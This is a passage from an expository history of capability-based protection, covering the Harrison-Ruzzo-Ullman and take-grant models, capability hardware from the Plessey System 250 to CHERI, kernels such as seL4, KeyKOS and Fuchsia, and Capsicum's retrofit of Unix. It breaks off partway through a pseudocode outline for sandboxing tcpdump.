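Saltzer and Schroeder asked how to tell whether a user called O'Hara could gain access to file X in any way. Checking O'Hara's present rights is not enough, because O'Hara may be able to change the list of people with access, or change who may change that list, and so on. Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman turned this into a mathematical question in *Protection in Operating Systems* (1976).

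Their model consists of an access matrix and a fixed set of commands. Each command checks whether certain rights are present in certain cells. If they are, it carries out a series of steps, each of which enters or deletes a right, or creates or destroys a subject or an object. For example, a command might check that Alice owns a file and then enter "read" in Bob's cell for it. A command *leaks* a right if it enters that right in a cell that did not contain it. A starting matrix is *safe* for a right if no sequence of commands can leak it. Owners can always give access away, so the test is useful only if one first removes from the matrix the subjects one trusts not to do so.

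Harrison and colleagues proved that no algorithm can decide safety for every system and every starting matrix. They did it by building a Turing machine out of access rights. A Turing machine is a simple theoretical computer with a head that moves along an endless tape, reading and writing one symbol at a time. In the construction:

- Each cell of the tape is a subject, and each subject owns the next one, which keeps the cells in order.
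- The rights that a subject holds over itself record the symbol in its cell. The subject under the head also holds a right that stands for the machine's current state.
- Each move of the machine is a command that checks the current state and symbol, replaces them, and shifts the state to a neighbouring subject. If the head moves beyond the last cell, the command creates a new subject.

The right that stands for the final state leaks exactly when the machine reaches that state. No algorithm can determine whether an arbitrary Turing machine will ever reach its final state, so none can determine whether an arbitrary system will leak a given right.

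The theorem only rules out a single method that decides safety for every system, though Miller and Shapiro complained that people often remember it as saying that safety cannot be decided for any system. Harrison and colleagues gave an algorithm for systems in which every command performs one step, but they thought such systems too limited to be realistic, since even creating a file and recording its owner takes two steps. Safety is also decidable if commands cannot create anything, but it is as hard as any problem that a computer can solve with memory polynomial in the size of the input. In *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, Tripunitara and Li later found and repaired two errors in the original paper, one in a proof about single-step systems and the other in a mapping between two versions of the safety question, and the main theorem stands.

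In the same year, as the textbook chapter *Foundational Results* recounts, Jones, Lipton and Snyder presented a system for which one can decide safety in time proportional to its size. This became the *take-grant model*. Snyder (1980), in *Theft and Conspiracy in the Take-Grant Protection Model*, described it as a graph whose arrows stand for rights, with four rules for changing it:

- Take: if *x* has the "take" right over *y*, *x* can copy any right that *y* holds.
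- Grant: if *x* has the "grant" right over *y*, *x* can give *y* any right that *x* holds.
- Create: *x* can create a new subject or object and hold any rights over it.
- Remove: *x* can give up rights that it holds.

In a graph where every node is an active subject, one subject can acquire a right over another exactly when a chain of take or grant arrows, pointing in any direction, connects it to a subject that already holds that right. For example, if Alice can grant rights to Bob but cannot take any from him, she can still acquire his right to read a file. She creates a new object, *d*, with take and grant rights over it, and gives Bob the right to grant to *d*. Bob grants *d* the right to read the file, and Alice takes that right from *d*. Passive objects such as files complicate the condition because they cannot apply the rules themselves, but an algorithm can still test it in time proportional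 to the number of nodes and arrows.

The example depends on Bob's help. Snyder also defined theft, in which someone acquires a right without any original holder granting it. A subject can steal a right exactly when it lacks the right and can obtain the take right over someone who has it. The holder may still help unwittingly, for instance by granting another right that the thief needs. Snyder also showed how to calculate the smallest number of subjects that must take part.

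The test for sharing is close to the one for confinement in an object-capability system. If no chain of references joins two programs, no right can pass between them. A chain means only that a right might pass, because the test assumes that every program will pass on whatever it can.

### Who has access?

A real program may do much less for its callers than its permissions allow, which is why permission and authority differ. After Alice lends Bob the forwarder F, Bob has permission to use F but not Carol, yet he has authority to use Carol because F passes on his messages. Miller and Shapiro used this difference to explain why people had repeatedly claimed that revocation was impossible. If only permissions are considered, Alice never gave Bob access to Carol, and Bob still has everything Alice gave him after the revocation.

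The same difference makes listing who has access the hardest of the three problems. Forwarders allow revocation if the grantor plans ahead, and missing references limit the spread of rights, but both can make a list of permissions less informative. Karger and Herbert proposed in 1984 that a capability system should give a security officer investigating an incident a list of everyone with access to the compromised object. If that object were Carol, the list would show Alice and the forwarder but not Bob or Ted, whom Alice would have hidden just by following good practice.

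The officer could instead list everyone with a chain of references to Carol. That list would include Bob and Ted, but also programs that can reach Carol only through wrappers that refuse their requests. Miller and Shapiro recommended a compromise in which the auditor studies the code of a few small, trusted programs, such as forwarders and factories, and assumes the worst about the rest. The result is still an upper limit on what each program might do.

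Access control lists make it easier to see who may use a segment, though Saltzer and Schroeder wrote only that a list "apparently" shows this, because one must also ask who can change the list. Even a list that nobody can change shows only permissions, so it would omit someone like Bob, to whom Alice sends copies of the password file.

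## Processors with capabilities in hardware

Forwarders, membranes and confinement all depend on programs being unable to forge capabilities. A program must be able to copy a capability, store it and give it to another program. But if it could also use any pattern of bits as a capability, it could reach anything in memory. On an ordinary processor, an address is just a number, so a program can calculate any address and try to use it. In the 1970s several groups designed processors that could distinguish capabilities from ordinary numbers.

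### Separate segments or tagged words

Levy compared two ways of distinguishing capabilities from data in *Issues in Capability-Based Architectures* (1984). The simpler is to keep capabilities in their own memory segments, much like the C-lists of Dennis and Van Horn. Arithmetic and store instructions work only on data segments, while a few special instructions copy capabilities between capability segments. One bit per segment is enough to record its type. Programs can refer to a capability by a short index instead of a full address, and the system can ignore data segments when it has to find every capability for an object.

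The drawback of separate segments is that programmers often want to mix references and data. An employee's record might contain a salary and a reference to a photograph. The compiler then has to split the record in two, or store an index in place of the capability.

The alternative is to add a hidden *tag bit* to each word of memory, which shows whether the word is part of a capability. Only special instructions can set the tag. If an ordinary instruction changes the word, the hardware clears the tag, and the altered capability becomes plain data. Capabilities and ordinary data can therefore be stored side by side. One tag bit for every 32 bits adds about 3 percent to memory, and tags complicate the hardware. The system also has to preserve the tags when it moves memory to disk, and a search for capabilities has to cover every segment.

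Robert Fabry, who had worked on an early capability machine at the University of Chicago, predicted in 1974 that tags would win in the long run. He argued that the advantages of separate segments were all technological, while some of their disadvantages were intrinsic. Ten years later, Levy found that most designers had chosen separate segments, probably because high-level languages hid their inconvenience from programmers.

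### From index to data

The British company Plessey built the first working computer with capability hardware, which was also the first such computer to be sold. Levy described it in *The Plessey System 250*. Plessey intended it to control telephone exchanges and wanted an average of 50 years between failures. Up to eight processors shared the same memory, and the designers saw capabilities as a way to limit the damage a faulty processor could do to the work of the others.

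The System 250 used separate capability segments. A capability in memory occupied one 24-bit word, with eight bits for the rights and sixteen for an index into the System Capability Table. Each entry in this table gave the starting address and size of one segment. Suppose a program has a capability to read a segment of 100 words that starts at address 5,000, and it wants the word at position 7:

1. The program executes a "load capability" instruction, which specifies where the capability is in a capability segment.
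2. The processor reads the capability and uses its index to find the entry in the System Capability Table.
3. The processor copies the starting address and size from the entry, and the rights from the capability, into a capability register.
4. The program executes an ordinary load instruction that specifies this register and position 7.
5. The processor adds 7 to 5,000, checks that the result lies inside the segment and that the rights include reading, and fetches the word at address 5,007.

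If the program tries to access position 200 or to write, the processor blocks it at step 5. The first three steps happen only once, and later accesses through the same register skip the table. Since the capability in memory contains no address, the operating system can move the segment by changing its table entry and any registers that currently refer to it. However, the table must always stay in main memory, and at its maximum of about 65,000 entries, it would have taken up some 590,000 bytes.

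Most processors have a privileged mode in which the operating system can do anything, but the System 250 had none. Its operating system was a collection of services, each with its own block of capabilities. Programs called a service through an entry capability like the ones Dennis and Van Horn had proposed. The processor switched from the caller's block to the service's on each call, and switched back on return. Any programmer could add a service in the same way, without special rights.

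However, the switch was incomplete, because five capability registers kept their contents during a call to pass arguments quickly. Unless the caller cleared them first, the service could use any capability left there, and the caller could use any that the service left behind. Hardware faults also became more serious. Levy pointed out that a one-bit error in copying a capability could affect any process in the system, so everything that stored or carried capabilities needed careful error checking.

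### The price of indirection

Programs on the System 250 had to load capability registers themselves. In 1970 Roger Needham and Maurice Wilkes of the University of Cambridge began work on a processor that would load them automatically. Their computer, the CAP, ran from 1976 with its own operating system, file system and compilers. Levy's *The Cambridge CAP Computer* describes it as the first successful university capability system to include both hardware and software.

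In the CAP, each capability pointed to an entry in a table that belonged to the process, rather than to a system-wide table of segments. That entry pointed to a capability held by the parent process. The chain continued up to a process called the Master Coordinator, whose table was the only one that contained memory addresses. Unusually, a parent could write its child's capabilities as if they were ordinary data, without calling the operating system. The processor applied the limits at every step of the chain, so an invented entry could lead only to something the parent already had.

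To read one word, a user's process first had to read two capabilities and two table entries, which would have added four memory references to each access. The designers therefore added a *capability unit*, a set of 64 registers that held recently used capabilities and the addresses they led to. When a program used the same segment again, the processor could usually go straight to it. The registers stayed loaded when a program called a service with different capabilities, so the processor did not have to reload them all after a short call.

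The capability unit made the CAP practical, but the chain of processes was still not worthwhile. The unit also had to hold capabilities for the tables along the chain, and a deep tree of processes would soon have filled its 64 registers. In practice the CAP used only two levels, the Master Coordinator and the user processes below it, and the designers came to feel they had greatly overemphasized the tree. The tree also made capabilities harder to share. Processes could not simply copy capabilities to each other, because an index into one process's table meant nothing in another's.

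The mechanism for calling protected services proved more useful, and both the operating system and ordinary programs relied on it. But creating a new protected service for every file or message port took too much time and space, so the operating system used a kind of capability that needed less of both for its own objects. The meaning of these capabilities depended on software conventions.

### Tags in a business computer

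IBM delivered the System/38 in 1980 for databases and transaction processing. At first it supported only the programming languages COBOL and RPG III. In *The IBM System/38*, Levy expected it to become the most widespread object-based machine, at least for a while, because customers could buy it from IBM.

The System/38 had one tag bit for each 32-bit word. A capability, which IBM called a pointer, occupied four words, or 16 bytes. Before using a pointer, the machine checked that all four tags were set and that the pointer started at a multiple of 16 bytes. Without the second check, a program could combine the last two words of one pointer with the first two of the next to form a pointer that the system had never issued but that had all four tags set. When the machine wrote a page of memory to disk, it packed the tags into unused bytes of the first pointer on the page.

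IBM also made the System/38's identifiers long enough that the system never had to reuse one, so a pointer to a deleted object stopped working. On a machine that reuses identifiers, an old capability for a deleted file might give access to the next object that receives the same identifier, so the system must find all the old capabilities before reusing an identifier.

The System/38 was the only machine in Levy's survey that supported revocation directly. It had two kinds of pointer. An *authorized* pointer contained access rights and worked as a capability. Any process that received it could use it, and the object's owner could not take those rights back. An *unauthorized* pointer identified the object but contained no rights. Each time a process used one, the machine checked that process's user profile, which listed the objects the user could access. The owner could therefore revoke access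 by changing the profile, and could also list everyone who had access.

This is close to Saltzer and Schroeder's compromise of access lists on top of capabilities, and it also allows confused deputies, because the System/38 let a program keep its owner's profile while using its caller's. Sharing also took more work, because an owner who shared a tree of segments through unauthorized pointers had to grant each user access to each segment separately.

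IBM later moved away from capability addressing but kept the tags. *The PowerPC AS Tagged Memory Extensions* explains that on this computer line's later processors, an ordinary write to any part of a 16-byte block still clears its tag, and only special instructions can set it. Pointers in IBM i, the operating system for these machines, are still 16 bytes long.

### The Intel iAPX 432

Intel began designing the iAPX 432 in 1975 as an attempt to put a system much like Hydra, Carnegie Mellon University's capability-based operating system, onto chips. Intel announced it in 1981. According to Levy's *The Intel iAPX 432*, the design and layout of its three chips took more than 100 person-years. The hardware treated everything as an object, including processes and the processors themselves. It also did work normally left to the operating system, such as scheduling processes and passing messages.

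Intel combined the advantages of separate segments and tags by dividing each segment into a data part and a capability part. Capabilities and data could then belong to the same object without a tag on every word, and most objects needed one segment instead of two. A 32-bit capability contained two indices. The first selected an object table from a central directory, and the second selected a 16-byte descriptor in that table, which gave the object's address. Reading one byte could therefore take four memory references: to the capability, the directory, the object table and the byte itself. Small on-chip caches held recent translations to avoid some of these references.

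The 432 sold badly and became notorious for being slow. *Instruction Sets and Beyond* (Colwell, Hitchcock and colleagues, 1985) cited published tests in which it took 10 to 20 times as long as the VAX 11/780, a widely used minicomputer. Many people blamed the object design, because the 432 checked every memory reference against an object's boundaries and the program's rights. To test this, Colwell and colleagues ran small benchmarks on Intel's simulator, which recorded what the processor did in each cycle.

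They found several causes that had little to do with capabilities. The compiler for Ada, the machine's main programming language, did almost no optimization. It often repeated time-consuming calculations and needlessly changed the set of accessible objects. The processor had no data cache and no registers for local data, so it kept going back to memory, and it had only 16 pins to carry both addresses and data. It spent 25 to 40 percent of its time waiting for memory. Its instructions could be 6 to 321 bits long and start at any bit, but it spent only 3 percent of its time waiting for the instruction decoder.

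The object design slowed down procedure calls. Each call created a new protected context, which defined the objects the procedure could reach, and programmers could not turn this off. Colwell and colleagues calculated that the Dhrystone benchmark would have run 20 percent faster with a simpler call where protection was unnecessary. They regarded the lack of a simpler call as one mistaken design decision, since a machine can offer protected calls without protecting every call.

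Colwell and his co-authors estimated the share of each cause in a later paper, *Performance Effects of Architectural Complexity in the Intel 432* (1988). Smotherman, in *Intel 432 (1975-1985)*, summarizes their results:

| Cause | Estimated effect |
|---|---|
| Weak compiler | 25 to 35 percent of throughput lost |
| Instruction set design | a further 5 to 10 percent lost |
| The 432's style of object orientation, after corrections and hardware improvements | still two to three times slower |

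The first two losses add up to between 30 and 45 percent, so removing them would make the machine roughly 1.4 to 1.8 times as fast. That is a large gain but far from enough to match a VAX, so the improvements that Colwell and his co-authors proposed also included local registers, wider buses and a cache for capabilities. The last row of the table matters most for the argument about capabilities. It shows a slowdown of two to three times, which is serious but much smaller than the gap of 10 to 20 times that made the 432 notorious. That slowdown also comes from Intel's whole object system, of which capability addressing was one part.

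Colwell himself drew a stronger conclusion in messages from 1995 that Smotherman reproduces, writing that the 432 was slow "because it got some basic things wrong", not because it was object-oriented. He also rejected the popular explanation that the lookup tables had severely slowed it. The address cache had only four entries, and a miss set off a long search through the tables, but Colwell never saw this slow the machine much in his simulations.

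Cantrill (2008), in *Revisiting the Intel 432*, admired the 1988 paper but thought its evidence supported the opposite conclusion. The object design took up so much of the chip that Intel left out ordinary features such as registers and caches for data and instructions. The design also depended on a clever compiler that nobody wrote. The compiler Intel delivered put every function in its own protected environment, which made every call as slow as switching between processes. Cantrill thought the mistakes that Colwell had separated from the concept came from following the concept too rigidly. This is a fair criticism of putting a whole object system on the chips of 1981, but a weaker one of capabilities in general, because the System 250 had used them with ordinary registers years earlier.

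A test in 2026 supported the view that software was a large part of the problem. Hackaday's *Just How Bad Was The Intel IAPX432?* (2026) reported that a hobbyist, MarkTheQuasiEngineer, had built a computer around two original 432 chips and used it to calculate 2,048 digits of pi. An Intel 8086, a conventional processor of the same period, took 2.5 times as long with the same algorithm. The hobbyist suspected that poor compilers had done more harm than the basic design.

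The 432 program was hand-written, however, and ran in a single context, so it avoided the Ada compiler and the slow protected calls. In a forum discussion of the article, David Chisnall objected that calculating pi is almost entirely arithmetic and involves no memory management. The result shows that the 432 could do arithmetic at a respectable speed, but gives little indication of how long it took to cross from one protected context to another. A Hackaday reader who said they had worked at Intel during the project thought that the time these crossings took was enough by itself to make such machines commercially impractical.

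Levy had warned of the same danger in 1984, writing in *Issues in Capability-Based Architectures* that slow calls might push programmers towards fewer, larger protected units, the opposite of what designers intended. He was more optimistic about ordinary memory accesses. Every sophisticated processor already translated addresses through several tables and used caches to hide the delay, so he saw "probably no inherent reason" for capability machines to be slower.

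### CHERI

Tagged capabilities returned with CHERI, a project that SRI International and the University of Cambridge began in 2010. CHERI adds capabilities to conventional instruction sets and leaves objects, scheduling and messages to software. A capability replaces an ordinary pointer in a language such as C. It contains an address, the bounds of the memory it may reach and a set of permissions, and a hidden tag protects it from forgery. Since the bounds are in the capability, the processor does not have to look them up in an object table as the 432 did. But this also means that an owner cannot revoke access by changing a table entry, which is part of the problem Capstone tries to solve. Arm built CHERI into Morello, a prototype processor, and began sending boards to researchers in January 2022. In 2023 the processor designer Codasip announced a commercial core with CHERI, based on the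 open RISC-V instruction set.

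## Operating-system kernels built on capabilities

CHERI needs a new processor, but an operating system can provide capabilities on ordinary hardware. Most processors already stop programs from accessing the memory of the kernel, the privileged core of the operating system. The kernel can therefore keep capabilities in its own tables, much as Dennis and Van Horn proposed. It can then give each program only *handles*, numbers that stand for entries in that program's table, so a program gains no new access by making up a number.

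### Sending a capability in a message

seL4 is a microkernel, a kernel that provides only a few basic services, such as threads, memory and messages, and leaves file systems and most device drivers to ordinary programs. As Grosvenor and Walker (2026), in *seL4 Reference Manual*, explain, each thread has a *capability space*, a table or tree of tables in which each slot can hold one capability. Every system call uses a capability except one, with which a thread gives up the rest of its turn on the processor.

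For example, a file server might need to give an editor access to a page of memory. Both programs have capabilities for an *endpoint*, a kernel object through which threads exchange messages. In the server's table, slot 5 holds the capability for the endpoint and slot 9 holds the capability for the page.

1. The editor names an empty slot in its own table, say 12, and waits for a message at the endpoint.
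2. The server writes the number 9 into its message buffer and asks the kernel to send the message through slot 5.
3. The kernel looks up both slots in the server's table. If it cannot find the page capability, it sends nothing.
4. The kernel checks the server's rights to the endpoint. The server needs the Write right to send a message and the Grant right to include a capability.
5. The kernel copies the data to the editor and the page capability into the editor's slot 12. The server keeps its own copy.

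The editor can now use the page through slot 12. The editor's own slot 9 may hold something unrelated. If the server had lacked the Grant right, the kernel would have delivered the data without the capability.

The server can also *mint* a read-only copy of the page capability and send that instead. If it asks for a copy with more rights than the original, the kernel silently leaves out the extra rights. Minting can also attach a number called a *badge* to an endpoint capability. A server can give each client a capability with a different badge, which the client cannot change. The kernel delivers the badge with every message sent through that capability, so the server can tell the clients' requests apart.

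### Hydra and user-defined types

Carnegie Mellon built Hydra in the early 1970s for a computer made of up to 16 PDP-11 minicomputers. Hydra's designers wanted users to be able to write their own file systems and schedulers as ordinary programs (Wulf, Cohen and colleagues, *HYDRA*, 1974). The kernel therefore had to protect kinds of resource that the designers had not foreseen.

Each Hydra object had some data, a list of capabilities and a type. The type was itself an object that held the procedures for working on objects of that type, so a user could add a new kind of resource by creating a type object. Levy's *The Hydra System* (1984) gives the example of a message port. A client holds a capability for the port but cannot use it to read or change the port's contents directly. To send a message, the client passes this capability to the port type's "send" procedure. The kernel checks the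 capability's type and rights against a template stored with the procedure, then gives the procedure, but not the client, a stronger capability for the same port. Hydra called this *amplification*, and it served much the same purpose as a sealer and unsealer.

A caller could limit amplification by removing a right called ModifyRts from a capability before passing it to a procedure. Amplification could not restore that right, so the procedure could not change the object. But a procedure might need the right to work properly, and callers often could not predict the effect of removing it.

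The PDP-11s had no hardware for capabilities, so Hydra did all this in software. Calling a procedure with its own set of capabilities took more than 35 milliseconds. Wulf and colleagues had expected the mechanism to be too slow for small routines, such as one that calculates a sine, until better hardware arrived. The slow calls pushed programmers towards the larger protected units that Levy warned about. Hydra also gave every object the records needed for long-term storage, although measurements showed that more than 98 percent of objects disappeared without going to disk.

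Levy thought Hydra's greatest shortcoming was that programmers at Carnegie Mellon did not choose to use it. He quoted Lampson and Sturgis, who said of their earlier system that they had failed to realize that a kernel is not an operating system and had badly underestimated the work needed to make the system usable.

### KeyKOS

Tymshare, the company whose compiler had overwritten its billing file, started work on KeyKOS in 1975 because it needed accurate accounts, round-the-clock service and protection between customers who did not trust each other. Bomberger, Frantz and colleagues report in *The KeyKOS Nanokernel Architecture* that the system began running production applications on an IBM mainframe in January 1983.

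KeyKOS used capabilities, which it called keys, to allocate storage and processor time as well as to control access. A program that needed disk space had to have a key to a *space bank*, and a department that had bought a megabyte received a key to a bank with 256 pages of 4 kilobytes each. Another kind of key gave a process a set amount of processor time. A message could carry up to 4,096 bytes and four keys. On the System/370, the kernel transferred a message in about 90 instructions, so dividing a program into small protected parts was much more practical than on Hydra.

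KeyKOS used factories, like the one that held Max's calculator, to confine borrowed programs. In Hardy's patent, *Computer security system* (1986), the builder installs the program, seals the factory, and keeps only one special type of key to it. EROS, a later system, called its factories constructors. Shapiro's *Thinking About Capabilities* (2004) explains that a constructor tests for confinement by examining the capabilities that each new copy of the program will start with. If the program passes, a new copy can at first write only to the client that requested it, and any further permission must come from that client. A confined program may also start with a capability for another constructor if that constructor also makes confined programs.

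According to Miller and colleagues, Paul Karger wrote in 1988 that capability systems had a "fundamental inability" to solve the confinement problem, but acknowledged in the same work that KeyKOS achieved confinement with factories.

KeyKOS was also distinctive in saving its entire state, including running processes, every few minutes. It briefly stopped all processes while it found the pages that had changed, then let the processes continue while it wrote the changed pages to one of two reserved areas of the disk. Since the other area still held the previous state, a power failure during the write did no harm. At a trade show in 1990, the developers pulled the plug on request. Within 30 seconds of getting power back, the machine was running again with all its windows in place.

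Customers also had existing software. One developer spent six months building KeyNIX, a version of Unix that ran on KeyKOS and could run programs compiled for a Mach 2.5 system on the same hardware. Bomberger and colleagues compared the two:

| Operation | KeyNIX | Mach 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Ask for the process's number | 12,000 per second | 30,000 per second |
| Open and close a file | 714 per second | 2,777 per second |
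| Create a process and end it | 64 per second | 10 per second |
| Send data through a pipe and back | 0.588 MB per second | 1.05 MB per second |
| Run a disk access program | 4 seconds | 26 seconds |

KeyNIX was slow at trivial calls because each one required a switch to another process. Opening files was also slow because the developers had made every file's index record a separate process, to find out how finely they could divide the system. They warned that a serious comparison would need more careful analysis, and KeyNIX was a prototype without networking. Still, the results suggest that the overhead of capabilities depended heavily on where the designers put the boundaries between processes.

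### EROS and the question of speed

Jonathan Shapiro's EROS adapted the KeyKOS design to common processors. In *EROS*, Shapiro, Smith and Farber (1999) tested the general belief that capabilities and automatic saving made a system slow. They compared basic operations with similar ones in Linux, and the speeds were generally comparable. EROS was slower in only one of the seven measurements in their accompanying talk, a trivial system call, where KeyNIX had also been slower.

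Larry McVoy, whose lmbench tests had inspired the measurements, objected angrily to the comparison. McVoy (2022), in *Benchmarks*, accused Shapiro of copying the tests to get around lmbench's reporting rules and said the paper should never have been published. Another participant in the discussion thought the paper was meant to show off how nimble the system was, and that nobody should read it as a like-for-like comparison with commercial Unix. These small tests show that the basic operations of a capability system need not be slow, but they do not measure whole applications.

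EROS also added a restriction called *weak*. Any capability that a program fetches through a weak capability is itself read-only and weak, so the kernel provides something similar to a read-only membrane.

Existing software remained a problem even when capability systems were fast. During a discussion of EROS among Linux developers, tytso (1999), in *Some very thought-provoking ideas about OS architecture*, liked that programs would no longer use superuser rights by accident. But he pointed out that calls such as `open()` and `rename()` would need an extra argument for the capability, which would rule out compatibility with POSIX, the Unix standard.

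Researchers had verified the design of EROS's confinement mechanism, but Shapiro said in 2004 that the implementation was not verified and never would be. He also reported that EROS sent messages about as fast as L4, a microkernel known for its speed, and that L4's developers planned to adopt capabilities. seL4 came out of the L4 line, and its developers did verify the code.

### How seL4 manages memory and revocation

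Most kernels allocate memory for their own records whenever a program opens a file or starts a thread, so one program can exhaust memory that others need. seL4 allocates no memory for itself after start-up. Instead, programs hold capabilities for *untyped* memory, which are regions with no assigned use, and must supply memory from these regions for every kernel object they create.

A program with a capability for an untyped region can have the kernel *retype* part of it into an endpoint. The kernel takes the next unused part of the region, creates the endpoint there, and puts a capability with full rights into a slot the program chose. The program can also divide the region into smaller untyped regions and give one to a subordinate program, which cannot use more memory than it received.

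The kernel records where each capability came from in a *capability derivation tree*. The new endpoint capability is a child of the untyped capability, and copies of the endpoint capability are its children. When a program calls `revoke` on a capability, the kernel deletes all of that capability's descendants from every program's table but keeps the capability itself. If this removes the last capability for an object, the kernel destroys the object. A program can revoke the original untyped capability and then safely reuse the whole region, since no reference to its old contents remains.

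This solves the problem of Doe and Smith without a forwarder, because the kernel keeps track of where all the copies are. But for most objects the tree has only one level of copies. If Alice gives Bob a copy of a capability and Bob gives a copy to Ted, the kernel records Bob's and Ted's copies as siblings. Alice can revoke both, but Bob cannot revoke Ted's. Redell wanted grantors in the middle of a chain, like Bob, to be able to do so. Endpoints allow one more level, through badges.

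### What the integrity proof states and assumes

seL4 has about 10,000 lines of C code, few enough for its developers to prove, with a computer checking every step, that the code follows its specification. In 2011 they added a proof about access control. Sewell, Winwood and colleagues, in *seL4 Enforces Integrity*, first tried twice to show that seL4 follows the take-grant model directly. Both attempts ran into trouble because one seL4 call can combine several take-grant steps, and capabilities may move or disappear between them.

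They instead used a fixed policy as an upper limit. Each thread and kernel object receives a label, usually one for each component of the system, and the policy *p* lists the rights that each label may have over each other label. Let *s* be the state of the system before a kernel call and *s*′ the state after it. If *s* contains no authority beyond *p*, and *p* meets certain assumptions, then:

- Integrity: every change between *s* and *s*′ is one that *p* allows the running component to make.
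- Authority confinement: *s*′ contains no authority beyond *p*.

Since the second result restores the condition that the proof started from, both results also hold for the next call, as long as the component making that call meets the assumptions. There are four:

- The running component does not have full control over any other component.
- It has every right over itself.
- If one component can send capabilities to another through an endpoint, the two share a label.
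- If an interrupt may send a message somewhere, the running component may do so too, because interrupts can arrive at any time.

The third assumption is the strongest. In the earlier example, the file server and the editor would have to share a label because the server can send capabilities to the editor, and the proof would then not limit what either could do to the other. Sewell and colleagues saw no strong reason to forbid a trusted component from sending capabilities to an untrusted one, but they found that case hard to state precisely and had not needed it in practice.

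The test case was a device that connects a terminal to one of two networks with different levels of secrecy. A large, untrusted copy of Linux routes the traffic. When the user changes networks, a small router manager shuts Linux down and starts a fresh copy connected to the other network. The proof limits what Linux can do, regardless of what its millions of lines of code contain. It does not cover the router manager, which has full control over other components, so someone must verify that program separately.

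The integrity proof took about ten person-months and required no change to the kernel. It concerns only writing, so it does not show that a secret stays secret. *seL4*, by Murray, Matichuk and colleagues, later presented a proof about information flow for the kernel's 8,830 lines of C. *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*, by Klein, Andronick and colleagues, describes a further proof that the compiled binary matches the C code. The seL4 Foundation states that the security guarantees apply to a "correctly configured" system, which makes the first program to run especially important.

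### Starting with all the authority

In a pure capability system, a program can receive authority only from another program that already has it, so the first program must start with all the authority in the system. When seL4 starts, the kernel reserves the memory it needs and creates one thread. It gives this thread capabilities for all the remaining memory and for global resources such as interrupts, along with a page that lists which capability is in which slot.

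The first thread then builds the rest of the system. To start a device driver, for example, it retypes some memory into a thread, an address space and a capability table. It copies into that table only what the driver needs, such as a capability for one device's interrupt and an endpoint for receiving requests, and starts the thread. The driver can pass on some of its own authority in the same way. If a mistake in the first thread's program gives a component too much authority, the kernel will still allow the component to use it. Sewell and colleagues left certifying this initial set-up to future work.

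KeyKOS and EROS went through this process only at installation. After that, they restarted from the last saved state, in which every program already had its capabilities. Shapiro considered this the simplest way to start securely, because nobody has to show at each restart that the first program gives up its authority correctly. It is enough to show that the original state was safe and that every later state followed from it by correct steps.

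### Fuchsia

Google's Fuchsia is the large commercial example of a capability-based operating system. Its kernel, Zircon, keeps a table of handles for each process, and each handle carries rights such as reading, writing, duplicating and transferring. A process can duplicate a handle with fewer rights but not with more. It can also send handles in messages, but unlike in seL4, the sender loses the handle unless it duplicated it first. Zircon is less strict than seL4 about resources. A process can normally create a memory object without presenting a handle that authorizes it, although system policy can forbid this.

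Above the kernel, Fuchsia divides software into *components* arranged in a tree. Each component has a manifest, a file that lists the capabilities it uses and those it offers to its children. For example, a weather program that needs the network must request the network service in its manifest, and its parent's manifest must offer that service. If the parent does not provide the service itself, it must obtain it from its own parent or another child. A system program called the component manager follows this chain and connects the weather program to the service. If any link is missing, the connection fails.

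Each component sees only its own set of names, so the same path can lead to different services in two components. Manifests allow review of a system's intended connections before it runs. Programs have to pass handles at run time for a document that the user chooses later.

Both systems are used mainly in dedicated devices. Boeing flew an autonomous helicopter with seL4 in a US military research programme, and the Chinese carmaker NIO uses the kernel in SkyOS, its vehicle operating system. Google released Fuchsia to the public in 2021 as an update for its Nest Hub smart display, and later moved other Nest Hub models to it. The makers of such devices choose nearly all the software on them, so they can adopt a new kernel without asking users to give up their existing programs.

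## Capsicum and the retrofit of Unix

Unix users cannot move to seL4 or Fuchsia without giving up most of their programs, but Unix already has something close to a capability, the file descriptor. A file descriptor is the number of an entry in a table of open files that the kernel keeps for each process. Anderson's *A Comparison of Unix Sandboxing Techniques* traces this arrangement back through Multics to Dennis and Van Horn's C-list. A program can pass descriptors to the programs it starts or send them to other processes through a local socket.

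Descriptors fall short of capabilities in two ways. First, their rights are broad and hard to reduce. A program that has opened a file for reading and writing cannot make a read-only copy of the descriptor for a less trusted helper, and even a read-only descriptor can be enough to change the file's permissions with `fchmod`. Second, and more importantly, programs do not have to rely on the descriptors they are given. Even `cat`, when the shell gives it two open files, can still open the user's other files by name.

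### Rights on descriptors and a mode without global names

*Capsicum*, a 2010 paper by Watson, Anderson and two colleagues, presented an extension to FreeBSD, a free Unix-like system, that addresses both gaps. Two of the four worked at the University of Cambridge and two at Google.

Capsicum adds about 60 rights that a descriptor can carry. For example, `pread`, which reads from a given position in a file, needs the right CAP_READ. `read` also moves the file's current position, so it needs CAP_SEEK as well. A program can remove rights from a descriptor but never add them. Two descriptors for the same file can have different rights, so a program can keep full access and give a helper a descriptor with fewer rights. The kernel checks these rights in the one function that turns a descriptor number into an open file. Watson and colleagues required every caller of that function to specify the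 rights it needed, so the compiler would report any caller they had missed.

The second addition is *capability mode*, which a process enters by calling `cap_enter`. The process and all its later children stay in this mode until they exit. They can no longer use global names, such as file paths, process numbers and network addresses. They can use the descriptors they already have, derive new ones from them, or receive more from other processes. If descriptor 4 refers to the directory `/lib`, the process can use it to open `libc.so.7` inside that directory, but the kernel refuses `/etc/passwd` and `../etc/passwd`. The 2010 version refused every path containing "..", even a harmless one, because two cooperating processes might otherwise rearrange the directories during a lookup and reach files outside the permitted one.

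Some system calls needed individual decisions. `sysctl` reports settings and statistics about both the calling process and the whole machine, including the machine's network connections. Watson and colleagues allowed about 30 of its 3,000 parameters in capability mode. FreeBSD now allows about 60 of more than 15,000, according to its *CAPSICUM(4)* manual page.

An seL4 system has to distribute all its authority from the first thread. *An Overview of Capsicum* (2015) explains that Capsicum avoids this because an ordinary program can collect its descriptors with the user's authority and then give up that authority. Capabilities also do not override Unix file permissions.

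A program that opens files before entering capability mode can still be a confused deputy. Suppose Hardy's compiler opened the output file that its user named, then entered capability mode. If the user had named the billing file, the compiler would already have opened it with its own authority. Capsicum prevents that mistake only if the user's shell opens the file and passes the descriptor to the compiler.

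### Sandboxing tcpdump

Capsicum is better suited to containing a program that an attacker takes over through hostile input. `tcpdump`, which prints the packets arriving on a network connection, is such a program. It normally starts with superuser rights so that it can open the capture device, and it then has to interpret complicated data sent by strangers. It had a long history of security holes. The converted program works in this order:

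```
device = open the capture device
install the user's filter on device
limit standard input to: get status
limit standard output and standard error to:
    get status, seek, write
cap_enter()
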